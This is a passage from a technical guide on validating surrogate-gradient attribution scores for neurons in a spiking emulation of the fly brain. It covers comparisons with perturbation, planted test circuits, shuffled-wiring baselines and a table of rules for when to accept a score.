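| Shapley values from black patches | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Shapley values from blurred patches | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The surrogate scores were much better than chance, but the best perturbation method beat them in both tests. The Shapley values had a large advantage only when they used the same replacement as the test, which is consistent with FlyHack's results. For a typical image, the sum of the surrogate scores also differed from the total change in the output by about a quarter.

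This is encouraging for input scores, but a method can find the right part of an image and still give the wrong scores to the neurons that process it.

Researchers sometimes treat surrogate scores as a measure of importance without testing them against interventions. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026) uses the size of the surrogate gradient to help decide which parts of a spiking network to remove, and describes high-scoring neurons as "genuinely critical". But a neuron whose input takes it far past the firing threshold can be just as necessary and still get a low score.

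For the fly, the missing experiment would need little computing time. Most of the work would be writing a simulator that can do the backward pass.

### Planted circuits

Analysts can also test a method on a network whose workings they already know. Language-model researchers can use Tracr, which turns a written program into the weights of a network. *SPADE* uses image classifiers with planted "Trojan" patches, which trigger a particular answer, and checks whether saliency maps highlight the patch. Ordinary saliency maps had an AUROC of about 0.88 in this test.

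*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) shows why one planted circuit is not enough. It describes two hand-built recurrent networks that detect the same sequences of symbols in a string. Integrated gradients performed close to the best possible on the network that counts, but close to random on the other, which moves between a fixed set of states. Saliency maps also failed on the second network because they gave nonzero scores only to the last symbol. Removing one symbol at a time worked considerably better.

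For their two-sensor task, Nguyen and colleagues planted a rule in the data rather than in the network. They knew how the labels depended on the sensors, but a trained network can reach the right answer in some other way.

An analyst can build planted circuits from the fly model's own neurons, which need about 160 simultaneous synaptic inputs to fire. Each of these circuits has its own readout neuron, which fires once when nothing is silenced:

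| Planted neuron | Spikes lost when silenced | Likely reason for a wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Relay, which supplies all 170 of the readout's synapses | 1 | A score near zero means the gradient faded or the slope is too steep |
| Minor input, which supplies 8 of the 170 | 0 | A high score means the method measures share of input, not need |
| Backup, one of two neurons that each supply 170 | 0 alone, 1 with its partner | A high score for one alone means the method is measuring a joint effect |
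| Brake, which stops another cell from suppressing the readout | 1 | A score of zero means the method considers only spikes that occurred |
| Bystander, which fires but has no route to the readout | 0 | Any other score means there is an error in the code |

The analyst should first silence each planted neuron to confirm that this has the expected effect. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because the fly brain also has loops and neurons with hundreds of weak inputs.

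Logical proofs can also supply known answers for small networks. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) starts with facts about which input neurons fired and which didn't, then drops each fact if the others still guarantee the network's output, until no more can be dropped. This method explains the output in terms of input neurons rather than internal ones, and it would be hard to apply to a fly brain because every step requires a proof about the whole network.

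### Randomised wiring

If a method gives similar scores after someone scrambles the network's connections, the scores can't contain much information about the original wiring. As Hu and colleagues note, saliency methods can produce convincing patterns that have little to do with the network's computation.

The test needs some care in the fly model, because sugar hardly ever activated MN9 after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights. If MN9 already doesn't spike, silencing a neuron that excites the pathway to it can't lower its spike count, but a fast-sigmoid surrogate would still give many such neurons nonzero scores.

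The analyst can use those false scores as a baseline by computing surrogate scores in 20 or more shuffled networks, where there is no response to explain. If a neuron's score in the real network is within the range of the shuffled scores, it isn't evidence that the neuron matters.

The analyst should also compare the method with two simple rankings, by firing rate and by number of synapses onto MN9. If either ranking predicts the measured effects as well as the gradient does, the gradient has not improved the predictions.

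### When to accept a score

The following rule applies to neurons in an emulation. Its cutoffs are a matter of judgement, and the analyst should set them before seeing the results.

| Result of the checks | What to do |
|---|---|
| The analyst has silenced the neuron directly, with enough runs | Report the measured effect and ignore the score |
| The method passes the planted and shuffled tests. In the random sample as well as the top 40, at least nine in ten clear effects have the right sign and most scores are within 25% of the measured effect. The scores are stable across seeds and settings | Accept scores for neurons that nobody has silenced, and report the typical error from the random sample |
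| High scorers usually matter, but the sizes are wrong | Use the scores only to choose which neurons to silence next |
| The random sample contains an important neuron with a low score | Silence more neurons, starting with others of the same kind, such as inhibitory neurons |
| A neuron's rank or sign changes with the slope, seed or proxy | Silence that neuron |
| The scores are no better than those from shuffled wiring, or the measured effects are too noisy to compare | Report no answer |

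If the analyst runs out of computing time before silencing a doubtful neuron, that neuron's entry should also be "no answer". If the analyst entered the attribution score instead, readers would mistake an estimate for a measured effect.

A neuron can fail the check even though its gradient is correct. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, but silencing is a large change, and the rest of the network may react to it. In language models, for example, later components partly compensate for a missing one, by an amount that varies with the input. To test whether the gradient is wrong or the change was too large, the analyst can weaken the neuron's outgoing weights by 5% or 10% over many runs. If the gradient predicts the effect of this weakening but not of silencing, the analyst should report it as valid for small changes only.
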